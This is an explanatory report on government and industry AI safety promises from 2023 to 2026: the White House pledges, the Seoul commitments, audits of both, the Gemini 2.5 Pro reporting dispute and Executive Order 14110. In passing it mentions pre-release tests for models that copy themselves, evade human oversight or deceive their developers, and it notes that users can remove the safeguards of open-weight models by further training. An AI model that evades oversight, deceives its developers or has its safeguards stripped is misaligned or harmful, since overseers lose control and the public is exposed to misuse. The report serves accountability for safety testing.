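# Government commitments on AI safety before release and on protecting citizens from AI harms

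## What governments promise about AI safety and how a promise becomes a rule

Since 2023, national governments have made promises about the safety of advanced artificial intelligence (AI). They have signed declarations at summits, obtained pledges from AI developers, given orders to their own agencies and, in some places, passed laws. Most of these promises concern frontier models, meaning general-purpose models at or near the highest capability available at the time. A general-purpose model can draft a contract, find a flaw in a computer program or answer a question about chemistry, so its risks are much harder to list in advance than those of software built for one task.

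"Safety" has no settled meaning. The British government takes it to mean preventing and mitigating harms from AI, whether accidental or deliberate, according to Rough's *AI safety* (2026), a briefing for the UK Parliament. Researchers still disagree about what the risks are, how likely they are and how best to reduce them. Citizens therefore learn little from a promise of safety until it is clear who must do what, to which models, and who can step in if they don't.

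### Three promises

In the Cabinet Office press release *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks*, dated 12 October 2026, Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, told developers, "if you cannot adequately control the risks, do not release the system." Ministers also promised to consider stronger legal protection for essential services such as hospitals, and planned to extend pilots in which frontier AI searches government systems for security flaws.

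The promise behind Narayan's warning is that models will be safe before their developers release them. A second promise is that the state will protect people from AI harms such as faked intimate images and chatbots that hurt children. Governments mostly try to keep this promise after release, through rules for those who sell or use AI products. The third is that governments will use AI to protect people, which the state has to do itself.

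One harm can fall under more than one promise. According to *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026), whether a model can produce sexual images of children depends on its training data and safety tuning, which the developer settles before release. But across the twenty jurisdictions, none of them home to a frontier developer, prohibitions cover what someone does with a system nearly four times as often as what a system can do. Where only use is prohibited, an authority has to wait for someone to misuse the model. It could punish deepfakes effectively without doing anything about the models that make them.

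The promises can also conflict, because the hacking ability that makes a model worth checking before release also makes it useful for defending computer systems. In *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, an executive order of 2 June 2026, President Trump told the National Security Agency (NSA) to identify "covered frontier models", the order's term for models whose hacking ability passes a classified threshold. He also told officials to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get access to such models, where appropriate, to defend themselves.

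### Whose promise it is

Strictly speaking, Narayan's line about not releasing the system is a demand on companies. Governments often present companies' pledges alongside their own commitments, so readers can easily confuse who promised what.

In July 2023, seven companies pledged internal and external security testing before release, some of it by independent experts, in the White House's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies*. The administration itself committed to developing an executive order and pursuing bipartisan legislation. The companies' pledge appeared under a heading about ensuring that products are safe before the public gets them, and the White House called this a "duty", according to WilmerHale's *Leading Tech Firms Agree to White House's AI Safeguards* (2023). The companies agreed to something narrower. They did not need approval from any particular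 outside group before a release, and they had to report risks such as bias but not eliminate them, according to Bloomberg Government's *Biden Vows to Stay 'Vigilant' on AI as Firms Unveil Safeguards*. A company could test a model, find it dangerous, release it anyway and still have kept its pledge on testing. Officials seem to have understood that the pledges were incomplete. When eight more companies joined that September, the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023) described the commitments as a "bridge to government action".

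The division is harder to see in the White House Accord on Super Intelligence of 29 September 2026, because President Trump signed it alongside the heads of six companies. In the long excerpts quoted in Republic World's *'Morally Binding' But Voluntary*, the duties fall on the companies: internal controls, a team to check those controls, an outside auditor and a board committee. Trump called the Accord "morally binding". It creates no legal requirement or penalties and puts no federal agency in charge of supervision, according to National Law Review's *Trump's AI Accord*.

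### Five steps from statement to result

A promise can stall at several points between a minister's speech and a safer public. Five steps serve as the yardstick for every promise in the sections that follow:

1. **Public statement.** A minister, a president or a group of governments says what will happen.
2. **Instruction to agencies.** Someone with authority gives a named body a task, ideally with a deadline.
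3. **Rule or agreement.** A law, regulation or signed text sets out who does what.
4. **Practice.** Agencies and companies actually do it.
5. **Result.** Fewer people come to harm, or a dangerous model stays unreleased until its developer has fixed it.

The White House order of October 2023 moved from the first step to the second. In it, President Biden declared that AI "must be safe and secure" and directed agencies to follow that principle in carrying out the order's tasks. Some promises skip a step, as the Accord did when it went from statement to agreement without an instruction in between. Its signatories set dates only on 3 December 2026, when they agreed to form internal teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the month, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). By this measure, the Accord had reached the third step by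 early December and was moving toward the fourth.

A government can test AI models as promised and still fail to prevent the harm it promised to prevent, as an invented case shows. The prime minister of a small country announces that no AI model on sale there will help strangers break into hospital computers. On her orders, the national cyber agency signs an agreement with the largest developer that gives it two weeks to test each new model before release. The developer delivers its next model on time, and the testers report to the developer that the model can plan and carry out a break-in. But the agreement has no clause about what follows a bad report, so the developer releases the model on schedule. That spring, a gang uses it to lock a hospital out of its patient records. An official who counted only agreements signed and models tested would miss this failure.

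A promise can also fail after it becomes a rule, if the state can't enforce it. Narayan (2026), in *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI*, gives an example from the Industrial Revolution. Parliament had passed laws to protect children in mills and factories, but they achieved little because the state had no means of enforcing them. The state didn't create an inspectorate until 1833, and it had only four inspectors for thousands of mills.

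The fifth step is the hardest to judge. If no disaster follows a release, the tests may have worked, the model may never have been dangerous, or nobody may have tried to misuse it yet.

### Who can enforce a promise and who can undo it

Governments put their promises into instruments of very different strength.

| Instrument | What it is | Who can enforce it | Who can undo it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Declaration | A joint statement of aims by governments | Nobody | Any signatory, by disregarding it |
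| Voluntary commitment | A company's public promise that no law compels | Nobody in law; the press, customers and the threat of legislation add pressure | The company |
| Executive order | A US president's written instruction to federal agencies | The president, over the agencies | The same president or a later one; courts can block it |
| Agency guidance | An agency's advice on good practice or on how to follow a rule | Nobody, unless a law or contract makes it binding | The agency |
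| Statute | A law passed by a legislature | The authority it names, and the courts | The legislature; courts can strike it down; US federal law can override state law (pre-emption) |

States can sign or refuse a declaration with few consequences. The United States and the United Kingdom declined to sign the one at the Paris summit in February 2025. A year later, more than eighty states and organisations, including the United States and China, endorsed the New Delhi Declaration, according to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026). Treaties, however, bind the states that ratify them. The Council of Europe's 2024 AI convention needs five ratifications to take effect, including three from Council members. Even then, each party can choose how to apply it to private companies.

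A company that makes a voluntary commitment can also rewrite it. According to *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026), no institution can compel a frontier developer to change, delay or withdraw a release under such a commitment. The paper gives the example of Anthropic, which revised its main safety policy without consulting government bodies or the people affected. Outside observers thought the revision significantly weakened the policy. A company can also let a pledge lapse by saying nothing. After the 2024 election, reporters asked the 16 companies that had made pledges to the Biden White House whether they would stick to them. Only some explicitly said yes, according to FedScoop's *Where Biden's voluntary AI commitments go from here*, and Anthropic and Microsoft declined to comment.

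*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) observes that much of global AI policy rests on voluntary action. This makes some sense, because a government can obtain a pledge in weeks and can reach companies abroad that it has no power to regulate. Pledges probably work best when a law is the likely alternative. IBTimes UK's *Britain Signals AI Regulation Could Follow* reported that in August 2026 Narayan said Britain could legislate if its voluntary testing agreements stopped protecting the public. The pressure this puts on a developer depends on whether the developer believes Britain would do so.

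Executive orders have limited force over companies because the president commands the agencies, and the agencies can demand of a company only what a statute already allows. Trump's order of June 2026 states that it gives nobody a right to enforce it in court, and that nothing in its section on frontier models authorises a mandatory licence or permit for releasing one. Orders are also short-lived. Trump revoked Biden's order of October 2023 on his first day back in office, in January 2025.

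Schwab and colleagues found that only 22 percent of the relevant provisions in the twenty jurisdictions they studied are in binding law. Three-quarters of the binding instruments don't define general-purpose AI, while the careful definitions are in guidance and strategy papers, where precision matters least. Outside the European Union, none of the twenty jurisdictions legally requires developers to have their models evaluated.

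### Which models a promise covers

Any rule about frontier models must define which models it covers. The White House's 2023 pledges applied to generative models "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier", a phrase that Fist (2023) highlighted. Read literally, this wording exempted every model then on sale.

Lawmakers have more often used a compute threshold, under which a rule applies to models trained with more than a set number of arithmetic operations. California's Senate Bill 53, a 2025 state law, sets the threshold at 10^26 operations. This method is convenient because a developer can estimate the number before training begins, but two models trained with the same amount of computation can differ a good deal in what they can do. The June 2026 order instead bases its threshold on measured hacking ability. That is closer to the danger officials have in mind, but the benchmark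 is classified, so outsiders cannot check it.

### What happens in a pre-release test

A pre-release test checks a model for dangerous abilities and weak safeguards before customers or the public can use it. Much of the work is red-teaming, in which people or programs try to make the model do harm or fail. The developer's staff always have access. Outside testers usually get access by invitation. They come from private evaluators such as Apollo Research or from government bodies such as the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI).

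How much testers can learn depends first on the depth of their access. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three levels. With black-box access, testers enter requests and read the answers, sometimes along with the model's written reasoning. Grey-box access adds a partial view of the internals, such as the probabilities the model gives to each possible next word, and often the chance to train the model further on the testers' own data. White-box access gives testers everything, including the internal signals that pass through the network. Deeper access makes results more reliable but also creates more ways for a developer's secrets to leak.

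The version of the model matters as much. A model on public sale is trained to refuse dangerous requests, and separate filters may screen its inputs and outputs. If it declines to explain how to make a nerve agent, testers cannot tell whether it lacks the knowledge or the safeguards blocked the answer. They therefore ask for a "helpful-only" version, which has not been trained to refuse, with the filters off. To test the safeguards themselves, they need a version with the refusal training and any filters in place.

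Testers usually have little time with a model. The EU's voluntary Code of Practice for general-purpose AI treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations. UK AISI and Apollo Research had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025. Charnock and colleagues write that in three weeks or less, testers can find obvious weaknesses but usually cannot design new tests or repeat the ones that failed. A clean report after a few days is therefore fairly weak evidence of safety. Under the June 2026 order, a developer may give the US government access to a covered model for up to 30 days. This period comes before the developer's planned release to other trusted partners, which can be earlier than the public launch.

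Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, separate analysing a risk, which includes testing, from judging whether the risk is acceptable, which includes deciding whether to release. Many developers explain how they make that judgement in a safety framework, a published document that says which risks the company tests for and what it will do at each level of risk. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and OpenAI's Preparedness Framework are two of the best known. Neither the American nor the British government has a general power to overrule the company's conclusion. The House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee warned in *Guardrails for growth* (2026) that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee any action when public testers and the company disagree. The committee also found that Britain has yet to define which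 harms and levels of risk it would accept, so even a regulator with the power to stop a release would have no agreed standard for using that power.

The decision matters most for open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download. A developer that offers a model only through its own servers can still add a filter or withdraw the model after release. Once people have copied the parameters to their own machines, the developer can no longer do either, and users can remove the safeguards with further training. A government that wants these models to have effective safeguards therefore has to act before they are released.

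## The first public promises, 2023 and 2024, and how far they were kept

In July 2023, seven companies gave the White House pledges that were the first major commitments by leading AI developers to any government. The White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023) sets out the pledges in about three pages, as eight commitments grouped under three duties: to make sure products are safe before the public gets them, to build systems that put security first, and to earn people's trust.

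### Eight commitments, sixteen companies

Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI signed the White House's voluntary AI commitments in July 2023. Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI followed in September, and Apple joined in July 2024.

Under the safety duty, the companies agreed to red-team new models with their own staff and outside experts. Testers were to check whether a model could help with biological, chemical or radiological weapons, hack, control physical systems, copy itself, or cause social harms such as bias. The companies also agreed to "work toward" sharing information about dangers with one another and governments.

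Under the security duty, companies promised to protect the weights of unreleased models (the trained parameters, the most valuable thing a thief could take) and to reward outsiders who reported flaws. The remaining four commitments concerned trust. Companies promised to mark AI-generated audio and images so that people could recognise them, report publicly what their models can and cannot do, research the risks AI poses to society, and build AI that helps with problems such as cancer and climate change.

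The commitments are weaker than the duties stated above them. The safety duty includes making the results of risk assessments public, but the matching commitment covers dangerous capabilities only "to the extent that these are responsible to publicly disclose". Other commitments require effort without specifying how much. For example, companies "commit generally" to protecting children, which almost any company could say it had done.

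The scope clause narrowed the promise further. The July text exempted models already on sale, and its commitments about particular models applied to a new model only if it surpassed leading models such as GPT-4, Claude 2, PaLM 2, Titan and DALL-E 2. A company some way behind the leaders could therefore release a new flagship model without being committed to red-teaming it. For the September signatories, the White House changed the test to cover models stronger than "the current most advanced model produced by the company making the commitment". This made more sense for firms such as Adobe and Salesforce, which were not competing to build the world's strongest general-purpose model.

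Nobody was assigned to check whether the companies kept their commitments. AP's *White House sets AI safeguard agreements with Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft* (2023) pointed out on the day of the announcement that some commitments called for outside oversight but did not say who would audit the technology or hold the companies to account. The White House Accord of 2026, by contrast, requires an outside auditor. The companies said they intended the 2023 commitments to last until regulations on substantially the same issues came into force. President Trump's revocation of Biden's executive order in January 2025 did not cancel the commitments.

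### An audit from public evidence

A year after the first signatures, the journalist Melissa Heikkilä asked the seven original companies for MIT Technology Review what they had done, and six replied. Heikkilä found signs of red-teaming, watermarking and spending on safety research, and less on information sharing or public reporting. The first comprehensive audit came in 2025, when Wang, Huang and colleagues published *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*

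The researchers broke the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each tied to a phrase in the original text, and applied them to all 16 companies, for a total of 480 judgements. They looked for evidence that the company itself had published by 31 December 2024, and ignored leaks, press reports and outside analysis. When an indicator concerned a particular model, they assessed the company's flagship. Two of them scored every item independently, and the whole team settled disagreements.

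The average company scored 53%. OpenAI came top with 83%, or 25 of the 30 indicators, followed by Anthropic (80%), Google (77%) and Microsoft (73%). Apple came last with 13%, although it had signed only five months before the cut-off. The averages differ a good deal from one commitment to the next:

| Duty | Commitment | Indicators | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety | Red-teaming | 3 | 35% |
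| Safety | Information sharing | 4 | 53% |
| Security | Protecting model weights | 3 | 17% (23% in the detailed results) |
| Security | Rewarding outsiders who report flaws | 2 | 34% |
| Trust | Marking AI-generated audio and images | 4 | 92% |
| Trust | Public reporting | 7 | 64% |
| Trust | Research on societal risks | 4 | 55% |
| Trust | Help with society's greatest challenges | 3 | 35% |

The two figures for model weights differ because Wang and colleagues score Palantir inconsistently. They list it among eleven companies with a score of zero in their text but give it full marks in their charts. The overall average rounds to 53% either way.

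The commitment to protect model weights is also a good example of how the scoring works, because the promise is fairly concrete. It was scored on three questions: whether the company stores and handles its weights in a suitably secure environment, whether it runs a programme to detect insider threats, and whether it limits access to the weights to people whose jobs require it.

Anthropic earned the first point by describing specific protections for its weights, such as requiring two people to approve an action. It earned the second because its Responsible Scaling Policy mentions an insider risk programme. It missed the third because the policy discusses tools for managing access but does not specify that they restrict access to the weights, so it scored 67%. Google scored 33%, earning only the third point by saying that it limits access to staff with a business need. The researchers found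 nothing on how Google secures the weights of its Gemini models or watches for insiders.

The scores measure what companies have disclosed, so they don't show that Anthropic lets any employee copy its weights or that Google leaves Gemini unguarded. Only the sixth commitment, on public reporting, obliged companies to publish anything, and they have decent reasons not to describe their defences to potential thieves. IBM sells security services of this kind to clients, but it scored zero because it hadn't clearly said that it uses them when training its own Granite models.

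The same problem affects red-teaming, the commitment closest to the promise of safety before release. Six companies scored zero on it: Adobe, Apple, IBM, Inflection, Palantir and Salesforce. Yet Adobe and Apple both reported that their staff red-team their models. They lost the point for internal testing because they did not say which risks the testers examined. A zero can therefore mean that the company broke its promise, kept it without saying so, or described its work too vaguely for anyone to tell. For some July signatories, it may also mean that their flagship model was never strong enough to fall within the scope clause.

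High scores need careful interpretation too. The score for marking AI-generated content was 92% partly because companies whose flagship models produce no audio or images automatically received full marks. Among the eight companies that do make such models, the average was 84%, still the highest for any commitment. Wang and colleagues also gave credit for constructive steps without deducting points for conduct that had the opposite effect. Meta, for example, earned its point for protecting children by working with child-safety organisations, even though its platforms use end-to-end encryption, which hides child sexual exploitation from anyone trying to detect it.

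The firmest findings are about vague commitments and company secrecy. The two scorers studied the same short text and the same company documents, but at first they agreed on only 363 of the 480 judgements (about 76%) about whether a company had met an item. They attributed much of the disagreement to the wording of the commitments. Only OpenAI and Anthropic showed that they shared non-public information with the government, through agreements that gave the US AI Safety Institute direct access to their models.

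We can't tell from the audit whether the pledges changed anything, because it has no scores for the same companies before they signed and no comparison group of similar companies that never did. The researchers searched for evidence from the beginning of 2023, half a year before the first signatures, so a company could earn a point for a practice it had started that spring, before signing. The July 2023 signatories averaged 69% and the September group 45%. Signing earlier may not explain the gap, since both groups had more than 15 months to publish evidence. Wang and colleagues think it more likely that the first group's business already fitted the commitments better. They suggest that future signatories report after six months on what they did for each commitment, partly so that outsiders can see what changed. Companies would still be reporting on themselves, but others could check what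 they wrote.

### The Seoul promise not to release

The White House pledges did not cover what a company should do if its tests went badly. On 21 May 2024, at a summit that Britain and South Korea co-hosted in Seoul, 16 companies signed a text that did. Nine had already signed the White House pledges. The other seven were G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute from the United Arab Emirates, Naver and Samsung Electronics from South Korea, Mistral AI from France, xAI from the United States and Zhipu.ai from China.

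*Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (AGORA, 2024) repeats the substance of all eight White House commitments in one paragraph and then adds a procedure. First, a company sets thresholds at which a severe risk from a model would be intolerable unless reduced. It then assesses each frontier model against those thresholds before deployment and, where appropriate, before and during training. It explains in advance which safeguards would keep the risk below the threshold. If none can, the company promises "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all". Each signatory had to publish a safety framework explaining all this by the next summit, which France held in February 2025.

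This promise is much stronger on paper than the one from July 2023, but the companies set the thresholds themselves, with input from their home governments only "as appropriate". A company that sets its threshold high enough will never have to hold back a model. The signatories could also change their approach if they explained the change publicly, and could withhold details that were commercially sensitive or whose disclosure would increase risk.

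The Midas Project, a nonprofit that monitors technology companies, tracked whether the 16 signatories had kept the commitment and announced its results nine days after the deadline. Ten companies, including Meta, Mistral AI and xAI, had not publicly fulfilled every component (The Midas Project, 2025). Six received an F, and the highest grade was Anthropic's B-. The group found that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic addressed serious risks such as biological weapons, hacking and models that deceive their developers, but it criticised even companies that had published frameworks for vague thresholds that left out some risks.

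Grades of this sort depend on the grader, but anyone can read the wording of the frameworks. In its framework, Meta promised protections against theft only as far as "technically feasible and commercially practicable". Google said in its own that its adoption of the protocols might depend on whether other companies adopted similar ones. Neither qualification appears in the Seoul text. Google's reasoning has some merit, since one careful company achieves little if a careless rival releases an equally dangerous model a month later. But governments had announced the Seoul commitments as promises by each company, and such a promise is much less useful to the public if it lapses when a competitor fails to take similar precautions.

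More companies did publish in time. Four others joined the original 16 signatories, and *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, counted twelve developers with published policies, including at least one, Magic, that had not signed in Seoul. *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) assessed twelve frameworks in detail and found commitments so vague that outsiders could hardly predict what a company would do or determine afterwards whether it had kept its word. A company that adopted every leading practice already in use among its peers would have scored 54%, three times the median of about 18%. Most companies could therefore have scored far higher by copying what others had written.

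The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns for stronger action against catastrophic AI risk, publishes an index of company safety practices. In July 2026 its reviewers found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or eliminated earlier commitments to pause development if a model approached a danger threshold, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026). They called this "moving the goalposts". Anthropic received the highest grade, a C+, and xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed overall.

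There are reasons to discount the grades. All of the panel members whom Axios named share serious worries about advanced AI, and four of the nine companies, including all three that failed, did not answer the institute's survey. Mistral objected that the method penalises open-weight developers, whose customers can add their own safety controls. The finding about pauses is more reliable, because anyone can compare the old and new policies, which are public. It also concerns the central promise the companies made in Seoul. It is less clear whether any of the four broke that promise, because the Seoul text lets signatories revise their approach if they give public reasons. This is probably more a weakness in the Seoul text than a defence of the companies, since a company that may revise its rule on when to stop is most likely to do so when stopping would be expensive.

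### Google and the Gemini 2.5 Pro report

The best-documented dispute over these promises concerned Google's late report on Gemini 2.5 Pro. Google released the model on 25 March 2025, describing it as ahead of competitors on common benchmarks "by meaningful margins". At release, Google published no model card, the document in which developers usually describe a model's safety tests, limits and intended uses.

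Two weeks later, *Google's latest AI model is missing a key safety report* (Nolan and Kahn, 2025) reported that Google had made at least three relevant promises. In the White House commitments, it had agreed to publish reports, including safety evaluations, for all significant new public releases within scope. In October 2023 it had committed to the G7's voluntary code of conduct, which also called for public reporting. In Seoul it had promised to be transparent about its risk assessments and about any part that outsiders, including governments, had played in them. A Google DeepMind spokesperson replied that the company had tested the model before release and that a report was coming, but did not say whether any government institute had tested it.

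Google also argued that the release was "experimental". Tulsee Doshi, who headed product for Gemini, said on 3 April that the company used such releases to collect feedback and would publish a model card when the model went into full production. By then Google had offered the model to all its free users, who numbered in the hundreds of millions, according to TIME. Google published a short model card 22 days after the release, with only a brief section on safety tests. On 28 April it added a 17-page document with the evaluations. The document reported "significant" though not yet dangerous improvements in areas including hacking, and mentioned outside testers without naming them.

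Four months later, on 29 August, the activist group PauseAI published an open letter in which 60 British parliamentarians from several parties accused Google DeepMind of breaking its Seoul commitments. The signatories included the former defence secretary Des Browne and the digital rights campaigner Beeban Kidron. They called the delay "a troubling breach of trust with governments and the public" (Nolan, 2025, *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’*). They wanted Google to count a model as deployed once the public can use it, to publish safety reports on a fixed timetable, and to name every government agency and outside group that tests a model, with dates.

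Google replied that it was fulfilling its public commitments, including those from Seoul, and that its models undergo rigorous checks, "including by UK AISI and other third-party testers". It named Apollo Research, Dreadnode and Vaultis among the other testers. But it also told TIME that it had given UK AISI the model only after the release on 25 March, so the institute's findings could not have influenced the decision to release it.

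The parliamentarians' case against Google was stronger on disclosure than on timing. Their letter relied on a deadline that the commitments do not contain. Neither the White House text nor the Seoul text says how soon after a release a report must appear, so a lawyer could defend a delay of 22 or even 34 days. That defence is poor in substance, because the report is supposed to let people judge a model's risks, and hundreds of millions of people already had the model. Google also did not promise in Seoul that a government would test every model before release. Under the Seoul text, companies should consider outside evaluations only "as appropriate". But the text does commit them to explain how outsiders, "if at all", take part in assessing risks, and Google did not say until August whether or how UK AISI had taken part.

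Other companies also had gaps in their safety reporting. OpenAI published its safety report on Deep Research, a tool for long research tasks, 22 days after releasing it in February 2025. It published none for GPT-4.1, arguing that it was "not a frontier model" because OpenAI's reasoning models were stronger. That argument has some basis in the Seoul text, which covers only models that match or exceed the most advanced ones. Critics found Meta's report on Llama 4 thin, and by the time of the letter, xAI had published nothing on Grok 4, which it released in July. PauseAI said it had picked Google because DeepMind has its headquarters in London. The commitments include no penalties, so none of these companies faced one under them.

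### What governments said in their own names

Governments also made joint declarations, which show how their priorities shifted. In November 2023, 29 governments signed the Bletchley Declaration at the first AI safety summit, in England. They resolved to build policies "to ensure safety" from the risks of frontier AI. These policies would include more transparency from developers, "appropriate evaluation metrics, tools for safety testing", and the public-sector skills to use them. At the summit, some governments and companies also reached a separate agreement on government testing.

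Governments were most specific about testing at the Seoul summit in May 2024. Leaders of ten countries and the European Union signed the main declaration, which supported creating or expanding AI safety institutes and noted the companies' new commitments (Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources, *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit*, 2024). The next day, ministers from 27 countries and the EU went further and set out to develop shared risk thresholds for frontier AI before the French summit. The thresholds were to cover severe risks such as help with chemical or biological weapons and models that evade human oversight, according to Freshfields' *Seoul summit sees further developments in international governance of frontier AI*. China did not join the ministers.

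The ministers also wanted their safety institutes to work towards compatible guidelines for safety testing. They said an assessor might consider a model's capabilities, its foreseeable misuses and its "robustness against malicious adversarial attacks and manipulation" (quoted in Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit*). If governments had agreed on thresholds, the companies would have lost much of their freedom to choose convenient ones. Britain, the summit's co-host, had still not defined acceptable levels of risk for itself by 2026.

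The emphasis changed at the Paris summit in February 2025, which dropped the word "safety" from its name and became the AI Action Summit. Its declaration, the Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence, called for AI that is "open", "inclusive" and "ethical". China, France and India were among the signatories, which numbered 61 countries according to Computer Weekly's *AI Action Summit* and 58 according to The Brussels Times' *Paris Summit* (2025). The United States and Britain refused to sign, though both had backed the Seoul texts nine months earlier. Washington warned that regulation could hold back innovation, and Vice President JD Vance told the summit that pro-growth policies should come before safety.

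The United States objected more to international rules than to the mild language of declarations. It was among the many endorsers of the final declaration at the New Delhi summit in February 2026. Wide support is easier to get when a text requires little of its signatories, and analysts had expected few firm pledges from New Delhi, partly because the earlier summits had produced vague ones. On the day of the summit's closing talks, however, the head of the American delegation, Michael Kratsios, said, "We totally reject global governance of AI." The United States also signed a statement with India promising an approach "unapologetically friendly to entrepreneurship and innovation", Dawn reported.

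Other meetings in 2026 fit the same pattern. According to *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026), the G7 leaders adopted nine declarations in June, none of which mentioned the Hiroshima process, the source of the code of conduct that Google had accepted in 2023. Later that month the United States and 34 other countries signed a statement in favour of a pro-growth approach to AI. Before a United Nations dialogue in July, the organisers collected more than 1,500 written submissions on what it should cover. Governments were the only group to put capacity-building first, meaning help for countries that lack computing power, skills and institutions. This is understandable for a government whose country has no frontier developer and few of the benefits of AI. Most other groups put safety first.

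At a ministerial meeting in North Carolina in September 2026, all G20 members, including China and Russia, endorsed the Carolina Principles, non-binding guidelines drafted by the United States. Under the principles, governments should regulate AI sector by sector and avoid creating new regulatory bodies for it, according to Business Standard's *US secures G20 support for light-touch rules on AI, emerging tech*. Governments and industry would work together to vet new technologies, but governments should also weigh what would be lost by delaying a breakthrough product. They should look first to "existing sector-specific regulatory approaches", as quoted in MeriTalk's *G20 Members Back Light-Touch Approach to AI Regulation*, and write new rules only for what those approaches cannot handle. This sector-by-sector approach suits frontier models poorly, because the same model may serve a hospital,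 a bank and a would-be hacker, and no sector's regulator is responsible for what it can do before release.

In their accompanying statement, the G20 ministers presented safety as a condition for economic benefit, writing that new technologies will strengthen growth "when deployed in a secure and reliable manner". The US Commerce Department's *The AI Prosperity Compact* (2026), from the same meeting, has a blank for each signatory's name. Signatories pledge to put workers "at the heart of this AI-driven transformation" and to invest voluntarily in training. The compact does not mention testing models, dangerous capabilities or safety.

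The comparison with Bletchley has limits. The British summit was about the dangers of frontier AI, whereas the G20 ministers met to discuss innovation, so their language was likely to differ. Declarations are also an unreliable guide to what governments do at home. Three months before the North Carolina meeting, President Trump had ordered officials to arrange early government access to the strongest models. But unlike the Bletchley declaration, the G20 texts contained no shared commitment to build the means of testing. Jensen Huang, head of the chipmaker Nvidia, told reporters at the meeting that companies should be responsible for product safety, and that governments should regulate actual harm and leave "theoretical and hypothetical harm" alone. G20 leaders were due to adopt the principles at their summit in Florida in December 2026.

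## The US executive order of October 2023 and its revocation

When the White House announced the companies' pledges in July 2023, it also committed to issuing an executive order on AI. President Biden signed that order, Executive Order 14110, on 30 October 2023, and it remained in force for less than fifteen months. Unlike the voluntary pledges, it required developers of the most powerful models to report to the government.

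### From a principle to a list of deadlines

Biden's *Executive Order 14110* (Federal Register, 2023) begins with eight principles. The first is that AI must be safe and secure, which requires tests and safeguards for AI systems "before they are put to use". The principles had little force of their own, since agencies had to follow them only "as appropriate and consistent with applicable law".

The rest of the order mostly assigns tasks, many with a named official and a deadline counted from the day of signing. Agencies that oversee critical infrastructure had 90 days to assess the risks of using AI in it. The Treasury had 150 days to publish advice for banks on AI and cybersecurity. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the Commerce Department, had 270 days to write guidelines for red-teaming.

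For demands on private companies, Biden also needed a statute.

### What developers had to report

Biden used the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets presidents influence private industry in the interest of national defence. The Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026) describes the act's three parts. Title I lets the president make companies put federal contracts first, Title III provides money to expand production, and Title VII contains general provisions. Biden relied on one of these provisions, which lets the president demand information from companies, including for studies of whether American industry can support the country's defence.

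In section 4.2 of the order, he gave the Commerce Secretary 90 days to start requiring reports from any company that was developing a "dual-use foundation model" or intended to. The term meant a general-purpose model with at least tens of billions of parameters that could seriously threaten security, for example by helping non-experts make biological weapons, by automating powerful cyberattacks or by evading human control. A model counted even if its developer had added safeguards against such uses. Companies had to report on:

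- **Training:** which models they were training or planned to train, and how they protected the process from attackers.
- **Weights:** who owned and held the trained parameters, and how they were keeping them from thieves.
- **Tests:** how the model had performed in red-teaming, and what the company had done about any dangers.

The reporting duty began six months before NIST's red-teaming guidelines were due. Until then, companies had to report the results of any red-teaming they had already done on biological weapons, software flaws, self-copying and the use of tools to influence events. A company that had never tested whether its model could help with biological weapons would have had no such results to report.

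To give officials a simple way to tell which models were covered, the order applied the duty to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, or 10^23 for those trained mainly on biological sequences such as DNA, until the Commerce Department set its own technical conditions. (The section on the European Union discusses how well such thresholds work.) Owners of computing clusters with a theoretical capacity above 10^20 operations per second had to report where the clusters were and how powerful they were. A cluster running constantly at that speed would reach 10^26 operations in about eleven and a half days, so the government would learn who had the hardware to train a covered model, even if they had not announced one.

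Section 4.2 required developers to report to the government but not to get permission before releasing a model. If a developer's testers found that its new model could guide a novice through making a dangerous virus, the developer had to report the finding and any steps it had taken in response. It could then release the model, because the section gave no official the power to block the release. The section also didn't tie reports to release dates, so a company could comply in full and still have its model on sale before anyone in government had read the test results.

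### The first reports and the unfinished rule

On 26 January 2024, two days before its deadline, the Commerce Department sent a mandatory survey to the companies it had identified as developing or planning such models. The survey was meant to inform the government about "some of the most sensitive projects inside AI companies", according to Akin Gump's *White House Announces New Rules Requiring Tech Companies to Inform Government* (2024).

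In *AI companies to start safety test reports under Defense Production Act* (Boak, 2024), Ben Buchanan, the White House special adviser on AI, described a more ambitious aim, saying the government wanted "to know AI systems are safe before they're released to the public". The survey could not establish that. Companies had agreed on categories of tests but had no common standard, so two developers could test for the same danger in different ways and submit results that nobody could compare. The department treated the answers as confidential, which is reasonable for trade secrets and security measures, but the public can't tell what the companies reported or whether officials acted on it.

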